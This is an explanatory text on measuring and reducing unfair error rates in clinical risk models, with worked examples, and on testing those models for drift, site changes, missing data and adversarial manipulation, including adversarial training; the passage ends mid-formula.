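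A calibrated model can still be useless, or even discriminatory. If a model gave every younger patient in the example a 10% risk, it would be perfectly calibrated for that group, but at a 15% threshold it would miss all 100 cases. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by postal code, ignoring income and credit history. Its scores could be calibrated for Black and White applicants even as the bank turned down creditworthy Black people who live in areas with many defaults. Calibration also does not guarantee predictive parity. Even if the risks are accurate for two groups, their positive predictive values will differ if one group's flagged patients are mostly just above the threshold and the other's are far above it.

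Worst-group performance is a model's result on a metric, such as sensitivity, in the group where it performs worst. It can reveal poor performance that a good average hides. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, cites research on chest X-ray models in which underdiagnosis was highest among patients who belonged to more than one minority group, even when the overall AUROC was above 0.90. The measure can mislead when a condition is harder to predict in some patients, or when the worst group is so small that its result is mostly due to chance.

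Individual fairness requires similar patients to get similar outputs, without reference to groups. It addresses an easily understood harm, in which two people have the same symptoms and test results but only one gets treatment. However, "similar" is hard to define. If a health system measured similarity by past spending, it would treat a Black patient and a healthier White patient as alike, which is the error that Obermeyer and colleagues found. Only two of the 63 measures in the review by Matos and colleagues assessed individual fairness.

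### Why the measures conflict

The example passes equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails equalized odds, and no adjustment could make it pass all three while it still raises false alarms. Let p be the prevalence, meaning the share of a group with the condition, and let PPV be the positive predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. In a group of n patients, pn have the condition and the model catches (1 − FNR) × pn of them. For each case it catches, it raises (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − p)n healthy patients gives Chouldechova's formula:

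FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With a PPV of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 0.8 in both groups:

- Older patients: 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.8 = 22.9%
- Younger patients: 0.1/0.9 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.8 = 5.9%

Only the first factor differs, and it depends on the patients, not the model. A different model with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups would satisfy equalized odds. But 77% of the older patients it flagged would have the condition, compared with 47% of the younger ones.

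The same formula gives a rough idea of how much of the COMPAS gap was unavoidable. If 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffend, and both groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, the false positive rate for Black defendants has to be about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. The real gap was wider because the false negative rates differed too. Black defendants who reoffended were less likely than White ones to be rated low risk.

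Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores. They asked for calibration within groups, for the same average score among sick people in both groups, and for the same average score among healthy people in both groups. Call the average among the healthy x and the average among the sick y. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its prevalence, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to:

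x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p)

For the older patients this means x = 0.43 × (1 − y), and for the younger ones x = 0.11 × (1 − y). Both equations can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. The other exception is equal prevalence, which makes the two equations the same. A model can then meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. For yes-or-no flags, the three rates in Chouldechova's formula can also match if a model raises no false alarms, even if it misses some cases.

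Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prevalence is nearly equal across groups or prediction is nearly perfect. The result also applies to a doctor's estimates. If a larger share of women than men carry a disease, any imperfect way of estimating who carries it will misstate the risk for at least one sex, give healthy men and women different average risk estimates, or give male and female carriers different average risk estimates.

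Demographic parity conflicts with calibration when two groups differ in prevalence. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its prevalence, so the averages differ, but demographic parity requires them to be the same.

### Unequal error rates under an equal standard

A hospital that applies the same rule to every patient will usually get different error rates in different groups. Suppose it flags everyone whose true risk is above a threshold of 20%. A healthy 75-year-old is more likely to be above that threshold than a healthy 25-year-old, so the rule produces more false alarms among healthy older patients. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem infra-marginality. A double standard affects people close to the threshold, while error rates average over everyone on one side of it, so a difference in error rates doesn't show that the hospital is applying a double standard.

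They illustrate it with records from Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants for violent offences. Suppose that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a risk threshold of 25% for everybody. To equalize false positive rates with the least harm, a court would have to detain White defendants whose estimated risk was above 17%, but Black defendants only above 31%. (The paper assigns these thresholds to the opposite groups, but its argument works only this way round.) The court would then jail some White defendants below the 25% threshold and release some Black defendants above it. Most victims of those released would probably come from the defendants' own communities. This is a good argument against equalizing error rates automatically, but it assumes that the risk estimates, which rest on arrest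 records, are right.

A false positive rate can also fall without the predictions getting any better. In the same data, Corbett-Davies and Goel made the predictions for Black defendants steadily worse by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. This moved many people below the threshold. By the time the two groups' false positive rates were equal, the AUROC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. Adding low-risk people to a group can also lower its false positive rate. If the hospital in the example screened another 900 healthy younger patients and flagged none of them, the rate for younger patients would fall from 5.9% to 3.0%, although nothing would have changed for anyone already screened.

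Hardt and colleagues argue that under equalized odds, poor predictions for one group harm the institution, which then has a reason to collect better data about that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a gap in false positive rates is weak evidence of poor data. In Broward County, Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate than White defendants, yet the AUROC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.76 versus 0.75). Still, poor data is sometimes the cause, and an auditor who dismissed every gap as a difference between populations would miss those cases.

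In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups whose health differs. To investigate a gap, they suggest comparing each group with the whole population, reweighted to match the group's mix of some characteristic, such as age or severity of illness. If the gap disappears, the difference in mix accounts for it. But a bad model can also pass this test. If it handles severe cases badly in every group, adjusting for severity will hide the harm to a group with many severe cases, so the unadjusted gap still needs reporting. Even a gap explained by severity may not be justified, since patients may arrive sicker because they could not get care earlier.

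### Differences, ratios and small groups

Once a hospital has picked a quantity, it can compare groups by subtracting or dividing. Suppose a model misses 2% of cases in one group and 4% in another. The difference is 2 percentage points and the ratio is 2. If the model misses 40% and 42%, the difference is the same, but the ratio is only 1.05.

Ratios also depend on which way the rate is stated. If a model misses 2% of cases in one group and 4% in another, the second group's miss rate is twice the first's, but its sensitivity, the share of cases caught, is 0.98 times the first's (96% against 98%). The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb associated with US discrimination law, holds that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. A developer who applied it to sensitivity would approve this model despite the doubled miss rate. Matos and colleagues note that meeting the rule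 is neither necessary nor sufficient under the law.

For most clinical purposes the difference is more useful, because it can be stated directly as a number of patients. In *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025) tested a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care. They reported that it missed 23 more failures per 1,000 male patients than per 1,000 female patients with the same number of failures, a gap they thought might be acceptable. Reports should give each group's own rate beside the gap, because a fall in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80 may matter more or less to patients than a fall from 0.70 to 0.60.

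Either comparison can be very imprecise in small groups. In the invented hospital from earlier, the intensive care model missed 12 of 60 cases in group A and 18 of 40 in group B, a gap of 25 points. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 7 to 43 points, so the data are consistent with either a modest problem or a severe one. The precision of a false negative rate is limited by the number of cases, not the number of patients, and group B has only 40 cases among its 400 patients.

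Checking combinations of characteristics makes this worse. Matos and colleagues point out that an 80-year-old Black woman may face disadvantages that separate checks by age, race and sex would not detect. But splitting group B by sex and four age bands leaves about five cases in each subgroup. If the model misses two of the five, the interval for the miss rate runs from about 12% to 77%. Picking out the worst subgroup adds further error. Even if the true miss rate were 30% in all eight subgroups, at least one would have an observed miss rate of 60% or more about three times in four.

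Researchers rarely report confidence intervals for fairness measures, according to Matos and colleagues. Hoche and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, which means they drew many random samples from the test patients, with replacement, and recalculated the gap between groups each time. If the interval is wide and includes zero, the hospital has too little data to tell whether the model is fair. It may have to pool data from several years or sites to assess a small group.

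### A procedure for choosing

*KAISEN* reports every measure of fairness and leaves the hospital to decide which violations are unacceptable. That decision is easier if the hospital starts from the harm each kind of error would cause. For circulatory failure, Hoche and colleagues chose equal opportunity because missed cases are life-threatening. If a flag leads to surgery or a toxic drug, false positives deserve at least as much attention as missed cases. Hoche and colleagues also recommend equal opportunity when prevalence differs between groups, because its formula does not contain prevalence. But differences in prevalence can still matter, because at a fixed threshold a model will usually miss a larger share of cases in a group with generally lower risks.

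The choice of measure also depends on the form of the output. A doctor who discusses a 20% risk with a patient needs that number to be right for the patient's group, so the hospital should first check calibration within groups, preferably with a calibration plot and an AUROC for each. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, also focus on calibration. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) favors the family of measures that includes equalized odds, as more actionable in clinics. That preference makes most sense when the output is a yes-or-no flag, in which case the hospital should compare groups' error rates at the threshold it will use in practice.

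Net benefit by group is a helpful addition when a model flags people, but it is lower in groups with fewer cases even when the model works well. It is therefore more useful to compare the model with flagging everybody or nobody in the same group than to compare groups with each other. At a 20% threshold, the screening model's net benefit is 0.200 for older patients and 0.067 for younger ones. Flagging everybody would give 0.125 for older patients and −0.125 for younger ones, and flagging nobody would give zero, so the model helps both groups.

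A hospital can judge each group's errors separately if every flagged patient can get help, but not if the groups are competing for a fixed number of places. The Cava Lab's *Fair Machine Learning for Health Care* suggests that fair prioritization may matter more in triage, and error rates more in individual treatment. For a rationed programme, the best check is whether patients with the same score are equally sick whatever their group, as Obermeyer and colleagues tested. Demographic parity is a reasonable substitute if there is good reason to think that need is equal across groups and the records are wrong.

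Finally, the hospital should check whether it could reach equality by making the better-served group worse off. Suppose a model catches 80% of cases in one group and 60% in another. Suppressing a quarter of the correct alerts in the first group would close the gap, but 20 more patients would go untreated for every 100 cases in that group, and nobody would gain. Switching to a model that catches 85% and 70% would leave a 15-point gap but help both groups. Judged only by the gap, the first change would look fairer, so Matos and colleagues suggest framing fairness as a minimum acceptable performance for every group.

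Hoche and colleagues took a similar approach with neurological patients, the group on which their model performed worst. Drugs kept these patients' blood pressure high, so the standard definition of circulatory failure fitted them badly. Raising the pressure limit in the definition by 10 mmHg for this group increased the model's sensitivity from 0.48 to 0.63, with a small loss for respiratory patients. The new definition presumably also changed which events counted as failures, so some of the gain may have come from events that were easier to predict.

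## Reducing unequal errors and measuring what it costs in accuracy

Once a hospital has chosen a measure of fairness and found a gap between groups, it can change the training data, the training process, or the finished model's outputs. It should first look for a better prediction target and better data, because those can improve both accuracy and fairness. The methods below are for any gap that remains.

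### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing gives each training record a weight, chosen so that the outcome becomes equally common in every group. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past records, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, and that 80 patients in A and 20 in B had the outcome. For each combination of group and outcome, the developer works out how many records there would be if both groups had the overall rate of 10%, and divides that by the actual number:

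| | Actual records | Records at equal rates | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, had the outcome | 80 | 60 | 0.75 |
| A, did not | 520 | 540 | 1.04 |
| B, had the outcome | 20 | 40 | 2.00 |
| B, did not | 380 | 360 | 0.95 |

Training then runs as usual, except that an error on a record with a weight of 2 counts twice. This makes the model less likely to treat membership of group B, or any feature correlated with it, as a sign of low risk.

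Reweighing makes sense if doctors missed many of the cases in group B. But if the difference between 13% and 5% is real, the model will overestimate risk in B and underestimate it in A. Reweighing also doesn't guarantee anything about the finished model's error rates, so the hospital still has to measure them.

### Training with a penalty or a constraint

Ordinary training searches for the model with the lowest average loss, a number that grows as predictions get further from what happened. A fairness penalty adds a second term:

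average loss + λ × R

R measures the gap between groups, and λ sets how much weight that gap gets. Suppose the developer wants equal opportunity, and 60 patients in group A and 40 in group B had the outcome. The current model gave these patients an average risk of 0.50 in A and 0.30 in B, or 0.42 overall. A simple R adds up the groups' squared differences from the overall average, which gives (0.50 − 0.42)² + (0.30 − 0.42)² = 0.0208. Training minimizes the total of the average loss and λR. With λ at 1, closing the gap lowers this total if the average loss rises by less than 0.0208. With λ at 10, the limit is 0.208. The training program adjusts the model and recalculates both terms until the total stops falling. Repeating this for several values of λ gives the developer a range of models to choose from.

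A constraint instead caps the gap at, say, 5 percentage points, and the program searches for the most accurate model within that limit. A cap is easier to discuss with doctors and managers than λ, which has no natural unit. Both approaches require data on each patient's group during training, but the finished model can run without it.

### Setting a threshold for each group

The last option leaves the model alone and changes the score at which it triggers an action. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, describe a version for programmes with a fixed number of places:

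1. Rank the people in each group by score, using past data.
2. Going down each ranking, note what share of that group's true cases the list has reached so far.
3. Fill the places from both rankings, keeping those shares level, until no places remain.
4. Count the places each group received, and give each group that many in the next intake.

Suppose a programme has 200 places, and 150 people in group A and 100 in group B need one:

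| | One threshold | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Places for group A | 140 | 115 |
| People in need reached in A | 84 (56%) | 71 (47%) |
| Places for group B | 60 | 85 |
| People in need reached in B | 36 (36%) | 47 (47%) |
| Share of places that go to people in need | 60% | 59% |

The gap in sensitivity falls from 20 points to almost nothing, and the positive predictive value falls by one point. This loss is small because the change affects only people near the threshold, whose chances of being in need are similar. Of the 25 people in group A who lose a place, 13 needed it, compared with 11 of the 25 in group B who gain one.

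Equalized odds is harder to reach this way, because a single threshold per group sets both error rates together. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, first work out which pairs of sensitivity and false positive rate the model can achieve in each group. They then pick the pairs that meet the fairness limits with the least loss of accuracy, and reach them by choosing at random between thresholds. Two patients from the same group with the same score can therefore get different decisions, which a hospital might find hard to defend. On COMPAS and US census data, the method kept gaps in demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity within set limits simultaneously, while changing few decisions. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, which concern exact equality. Jiang and Dobriban also warn that estimates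 of the best thresholds can be very sensitive to noise when samples are small.

Group thresholds need only a model's outputs, so they suit a hospital that buys its model from a vendor and can't retrain it. But they treat people with the same score differently because of their group, which the law may forbid. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lending decisions based on race or sex and is commonly read as ruling out different models for different groups. US employment law discourages group-specific models in hiring. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, says a civil rights section of the Affordable Care Act may apply to federally funded health programmes. A hospital therefore needs legal advice before it sets thresholds by race.

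### When equal error rates must reduce accuracy

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that requiring equal error rates sets a lower limit on the overall error rate. If the available information does not fully separate the sick from the healthy in one group, even the best possible rule makes some errors there. Any rule with the same error rate inside and outside that group then has an overall error rate at least as high as the lowest error rate achievable in that group.

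Suppose the group makes up 20% of patients and its lowest possible error rate is 15%, compared with 5% for everyone else. The lowest overall error rate is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5% = 7%. Because the smaller group's rate can't go below 15%, equalizing the rates means raising everyone else's to at least 15%, which makes the overall rate at least 15% too. At 15%, errors among 1,000 patients rise from 70 to 150. All 80 extra errors fall on the larger group, and nobody in the smaller group benefits.

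Going part of the way costs less. If E is the error rate of everyone else divided by the error rate of the smaller group, averaging over the two groups gives:

overall error ≥ 15% × (0.2 + 0.8 × E)

With E at one third, this is the original 7%. At two thirds it is 11%, and at full equality it is 15%.

The theorem is correct, but it applies to real models with two limits. First, the group's minimum error rate depends on the inputs. If a new blood test brought it down from 15% to 8%, the hospital could have equal error rates at 8%, close to the original overall rate. Second, the theorem applies only to a cost that no rule can reduce to zero. Total errors usually meet that condition, but missed cases alone do not, because a model that flags everybody misses no one. Than lists false negative rates among the costs the framework covers, yet the theorem puts no limit on equalizing them. A hospital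 that wants equal sensitivity may have to accept more false alarms, but how many depends on the model and the patients.

### What limited data adds

Than also shows that, with limited data, no training method can guarantee small disparities across all problems where a perfect rule exists. This is a worst-case result, so it gives little indication of how large the gap will be at a particular hospital.

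Fallah and colleagues say more about ordinary cases. They study a single linear model that has to serve two groups. The developer chooses how much weight to give each group's errors. These weights determine a target model on the Pareto frontier, which the developer can only estimate from a sample. Suppose the weights are equal and the target model would have an average squared error of 10 in one group and 12 in the other. The estimated model might have errors of 8 and 14.2. The average across the two groups would rise only from 11 to 11.1, but the gap between them would more than triple, from 2 to 6.2.

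More data reduces the overall loss faster than it reduces the shift of error from one group to the other. In large samples, the loss is inversely proportional to the sample size, while the shift is inversely proportional to its square root. With 100 times as much data, the loss falls to about a hundredth and the shift to about a tenth. A developer can therefore have enough data for a good average and still miss the intended balance between groups.

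Fallah and colleagues also work out how many records a developer should collect from each group. If characteristics predict the outcome in much the same way in both groups, the developer should collect more from the group with more weight, noisier outcomes or more varied characteristics. If the groups are very different, roughly equal numbers are better, even when one group has more weight. These rules come from linear models, though the uneven effect on groups also appears in an extension to logistic regression.

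### Two early measurements

Theory does not settle how much accuracy is lost in practice, and two early studies had opposite results. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) used three US databases, the largest with about 8 million patients, to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission. They tried six fairness penalties at ten strengths each, on 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic. As the penalties for equal opportunity and equalized odds grew, performance fell in every group, with few exceptions, and calibration generally got worse. In a model of readmission, the strongest penalty for equal opportunity between the sexes widened the gap it was meant to narrow.

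Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects. One raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69 in the readmission model for Stanford's hospitals.

Rodolfa and colleagues found that reducing unequal errors caused almost no loss of accuracy. They had worked with government agencies to build models that chose 500 people for mental health outreach in a Kansas county, apartment buildings for safety inspections in San Jose, and 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador. They added a fourth case using public data on crowdfunding for US schools. Before adjustment, the models' sensitivity differed widely between groups. In Kansas, for example, it was 50% higher for white people than for others. The researchers set a threshold for each group using data from one period and tested the thresholds on data from a later one. The gaps shrank substantially, and the positive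 predictive value changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the methods change different things. The penalties that Pfohl and colleagues used compare groups' predictions across the whole range of risk. Training has to alter the predictions to make them match, which can worsen the ranking of patients within a group. Group thresholds change only the cutoff applied to each group's ranking, so the AUROC within each group can't fall. Pfohl and colleagues also acknowledge that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off compared with constraints.

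The policy programmes may also have been easy cases. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that small adjustments were enough because the programmes had few places and therefore high thresholds, with true cases common both just above and just below them. They expect a larger loss of accuracy when a programme selects a large share of people, or when the data predicts much less well for one group. They did not test these explanations fully, but in Kansas the loss stayed close to zero at every programme size they tried.

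### Recent tests

Narla applied the threshold optimizer from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn in eight evaluations using seven sources of data. One evaluation used records of 18,692 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam. In each of three models, the share of students predicted to pass initially differed between racial groups by 33 or 34 percentage points, and the optimizer cut these gaps by 96% or 97%. Accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points for a gradient boosting model, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, and by 14.8 points for logistic regression, but by only 1.0 point for a random forest, which averages many separately trained trees.

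Accuracy fell sharply for some models and barely changed for others, but much of the loss may come from a change in how thresholds were chosen rather than from fairness. The original models used a default threshold, which suits ordinary accuracy. The optimizer picked thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 90% of students pass. Predicting that everyone passes gives an accuracy of 90% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. A model that is right about 75% of those who pass and 75% of those who fail scores 75% on both measures. Choosing the second model for its higher balanced accuracy lowers ordinary accuracy by 15 points, even with no fairness requirement. Narla says that the measured losses include the effect of this change, but did not run the comparison that would separate it from the effect of the fairness requirement.

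Optimizing for equalized odds instead reduced the random forest's gap on that measure only from 0.524 to 0.472, while logistic regression's gap fell from 0.543 to 0.061.

*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested methods from all three stages, alone and in combination. On artificial data with known biases, the methods mostly worked. On average, single methods cut the equalized odds gap by 0.018 and lowered AUROC by 0.001, while combinations cut the gap by 0.033 and lowered AUROC by 0.013.

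Results on real patients were much worse. The researchers predicted stroke within two years for 11,160 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and compared groups by race and sex. Only 22% of single-method runs and 26% of combinations reduced the equalized odds gap. On average, single methods widened it by 0.072 and combinations by 0.163. This may be partly because the test patients came from different states and later years than the training patients, and 14.8% of them had a stroke, compared with 7.1% of the training patients. A method that narrows a gap among one set of patients may not do so among another.

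The best combination used reweighing and an ensemble trained on balanced samples of each group. For a random forest, it cut the equalized odds gap from 0.063 to 0.014 and lowered the AUROC from 0.824 to 0.813. But the researchers picked this result out of many, so some of the gain may be luck.

No single method works best for every prediction task. In Dehghani, Paiva and colleagues (2025), *Accuracy-fairness trade-off in ML for healthcare*, reweighing worked best for predicting stroke. Adversarial debiasing, which penalizes a model when a second model can guess a patient's group from its predictions, worked best for breast cancer, and changing decisions close to the threshold worked best for Alzheimer's disease. Combining methods did not reliably help in that study either, so a hospital has to test the candidate methods on its own patients.

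### Other reasons why results disagree

Whether an attempt to reduce a gap succeeds depends partly on how large the gap was to begin with. In Narla's evaluations, the optimizer reduced the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it began above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it began below 0.05. Several of the stroke models also started with small demographic parity gaps, which may partly explain why so many attempts made things worse. When a gap is already small, leaving the model unchanged is a serious option.

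Very small groups can reverse a result. Narla measured each gap between the highest and lowest groups, and the COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. With all groups included, the optimizer seemed to widen the logistic regression model's gap from 0.545 to 0.714. Among groups of at least 30 people, the gap fell from 0.385 to 0.187. With that minimum, the optimizer helped in 13 of the 14 cases with large gaps. One of the stroke models in *FairSelect* had an equalized odds gap of exactly 1 before any adjustment, which means an error rate of 0% in one group and 100% in another. That is hard to explain unless at least one group had very few cases.

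The choice of data for setting thresholds also matters. Narla's optimizer used the model's training data. A random forest fits its training data almost perfectly, so thresholds that look right on that data can fail on new people. In a test on school students, setting thresholds this way widened a forest's gap from 0.235 to 0.363, while setting them on records not used in training cut the gap to 0.007.

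Poor labels can make the loss of accuracy from making a model fairer look larger than it is, as may have happened with the arrest records used to test COMPAS. In the example with 200 places, switching to group thresholds removed 13 people recorded as in need and added 11. If two more of the people who gained places were in need but doctors had not recorded it, the switch did not reduce the number of people in need who got places. The loss can also look smaller than it is, if the missing records are mostly in the group that lost places.

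### Signs of a false gain

A gap between groups can shrink because the better-served group does worse, without anyone gaining. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that it follows naturally from requiring equality with the smallest loss of accuracy. Changing a decision reduces accuracy only slightly when the model is uncertain, and every group has such cases. Equalizing sensitivity with the least loss of accuracy therefore means flagging more of the uncertain cases in the worse-served group and fewer in the better-served one. Raising sensitivity in the worse-served group alone would mean changing decisions where the model is more confident, which reduces accuracy more. The researchers saw both groups move towards the middle when they ran slightly modified tutorial code from Fairlearn and sample code from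 a similar IBM toolkit.

Whether this is a real loss depends on the programme. If there are only 200 places, some people in group A lose theirs so that people in group B can have them. In cancer screening with enough scans for everyone, missing more cancers in one group doesn't help the other.

Several signs in the results should make a hospital suspicious:

- Sensitivity falls in every group. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite research on computer vision in which most fairness methods narrowed gaps by lowering average sensitivity for every group.
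- The model flags far more people in every group. One of Narla's lending models had predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The optimizer brought the ratio to 0.97, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from under 4%, when only 20% actually defaulted. Part of that jump probably came from the switch to balanced accuracy.
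- The total benefit shrinks. Meta changed its ad delivery to comply with a legal settlement, and *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the compliance metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.
- The gain appears only in the training data, or only in the best of many attempts.

To spot most of these problems, the hospital needs each group's sensitivity, false positive rate and flag rate from before and after the change.

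Like Matos and colleagues, Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer setting a minimum rate for every group to making rates equal. Suppose a model catches 80% of cases in group A and 60% in group B, and the hospital sets a minimum of 75%. The hospital lowers the threshold for B until the model catches 75% of cases, and leaves the threshold for A unchanged. If B has 100 cases and 900 healthy patients, and its false positive rate rises from 10% to 18%, the model finds 15 more cases and raises 72 more false alarms, or about five per extra case. A hospital that acts when a patient's risk reaches 10% accepts up to nine false alarms per case, so the change is worth making if staff can handle the extra alarms without neglecting group A.

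## Testing robustness and its cost in accuracy

A fairness adjustment, like the model itself, can work on one year's patients and fail on the next year's. Before deployment, a hospital should therefore test the model under the conditions most likely to make it fail. These include changes over time and deliberate attempts to fool the model, and each needs a different test.

### Five tests, from ordinary change to fraud

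The easiest test uses the hospital's own later records. The developer trains the model on patients admitted before a certain date and tests it on patients admitted later. A random split would put patients from the same months in both sets and hide any change over time. The test needs dated records and enough time for the outcomes to become known. It covers only changes during the test period, so a good result for 2019 would have been weak evidence of how a model would perform in April 2020, when Michigan paused its sepsis alerts. Sanderson and colleagues note that drift may make periodic retraining necessary, but that retraining without thorough testing can cause unintended changes. A retrained model should therefore go through the tests again.

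Testing a model at another site requires records from a hospital whose data was not used in training, with the outcome defined in the same way. It can expose faults that no test at the original hospital would find. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) cites models for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 that relied on hospital-specific markers in the images and did poorly at new hospitals. If the AUROC holds up at the new site but the predicted risks are too high or too low, recalibration may be enough. If the AUROC falls, the model is ranking patients by risk less accurately and probably needs retraining. Fairness gaps can also change at a new site. One external hospital can't represent all others, especially if it and the original hospital are both large teaching hospitals.

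Even the best type of model may change from one dataset to another. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2025) compared six types of model on two US databases. Models pretrained for tabular data had the best average ranks on emergency visits to one Boston hospital, while the gradient boosting method XGBoost led on intensive care stays at many hospitals. The databases also cover different departments and some different tasks, so the difference in hospitals may not be the only reason the results changed.

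Changes in coding or equipment can alter a model's inputs even when the patients stay the same. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, point out that in 2013 most US hospitals still coded diagnoses with a system from 1978, although its replacement had come out in 1990. The meaning of terms in electronic records also varies between hospitals, even those that use the same vendor. The best test is to run the same patients' data through the model twice, once with the old codes or scanner and once with the new. That requires paired records, which are expensive. A developer without them can simulate the change, for example by blurring images or altering their contrast, but a simulation covers only the changes the developer thought of.

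To test for missing inputs, the developer deletes values from complete records and checks how the predictions change. Deleting them at random is too easy a test, because in practice values go missing for a reason. For example, if doctors order a lactate test mainly when they suspect sepsis, a model may learn that a missing result means the patient is healthy. During a laboratory outage, it would then rate everyone as healthy. The developer should therefore delete whole groups of results, as an outage would, and needs to know which results were available when the model made each prediction. This test can't show how well the model would have performed if doctors had tested the patients they chose not to test.

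Some people in healthcare have motives to deliberately manipulate a model's inputs. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud in the US cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Some providers already "upcode", choosing the diagnosis codes that pay the most. If insurers start to require a model to confirm a diagnosis before they pay, a provider could profit from altering the patient's scan. A company running a drug trial could also profit from altering scans if a model measures whether tumours shrank. Swapping in another patient's scan is fairly easy to detect, because scans are often as distinctive as fingerprints, but a slightly altered scan still matches the right patient.

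To test for manipulation, the tester first specifies what an attacker can change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. The tester then searches for the most damaging change within those limits, which random noise would rarely produce.

A model that passes a robustness test may still fail against a stronger attack or a different kind. Most tests on images limit how much each pixel can change, and *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) argues that such changes may not resemble plausible variation between X-rays. Pixel limits don't apply to billing codes, so the test should instead try combinations of codes that are each truthful but together bring an unusually high payment.

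Medical image models without protection do badly on robustness tests. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), changing each pixel by at most 2.1% cut a diagnostic model's accuracy on 150 images from 89.3% to 62.0%. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that after changes of about 0.4%, models were right on only 6.4% of MRI scans, 23.9% of mammograms and 25.6% of CT scans.

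### How adversarial training works

The most common defence is adversarial training. Instead of the ordinary loss on each training example, it uses the worst loss an attacker could cause by changing the input x by an amount δ no larger than ε:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's settings, y for the correct label and L for the loss. At each step, the training program searches for the change to each input that raises the loss most, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the changed inputs. The search slows training, often by a factor of around ten.

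Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly but that are close enough to its decision boundary for a permitted change to make it wrong. If a model misclassifies 80 of 1,000 scans and an attacker could make it misclassify another 150, its ordinary error is 8%, its boundary error is 15%, and its robust error, the sum of the two, is 23%.

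The TRADES method minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty for the difference between the model's output on an input and its output on the nearby version that changes the output most. The developer sets the penalty's weight, much like the λ in a fairness penalty, and a larger weight pushes the decision boundary further from the data.

In some problems, reducing ordinary error can greatly increase robust error. Zhang and colleagues describe a line divided into narrow stripes that alternate between positive and negative. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can push any point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

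### An example where accuracy rules out robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a less artificial case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each example also has many weak features, which are mostly noise but average slightly above zero in class +1 and slightly below in class −1.

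Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in class +1 and a standard deviation of 1. Each has the right sign only 51% of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the average from about 0.03 to about −0.03, which gives it the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 doesn't change its sign.

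Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of e can have an accuracy under this attack of at most:

p/(1 − p) × e

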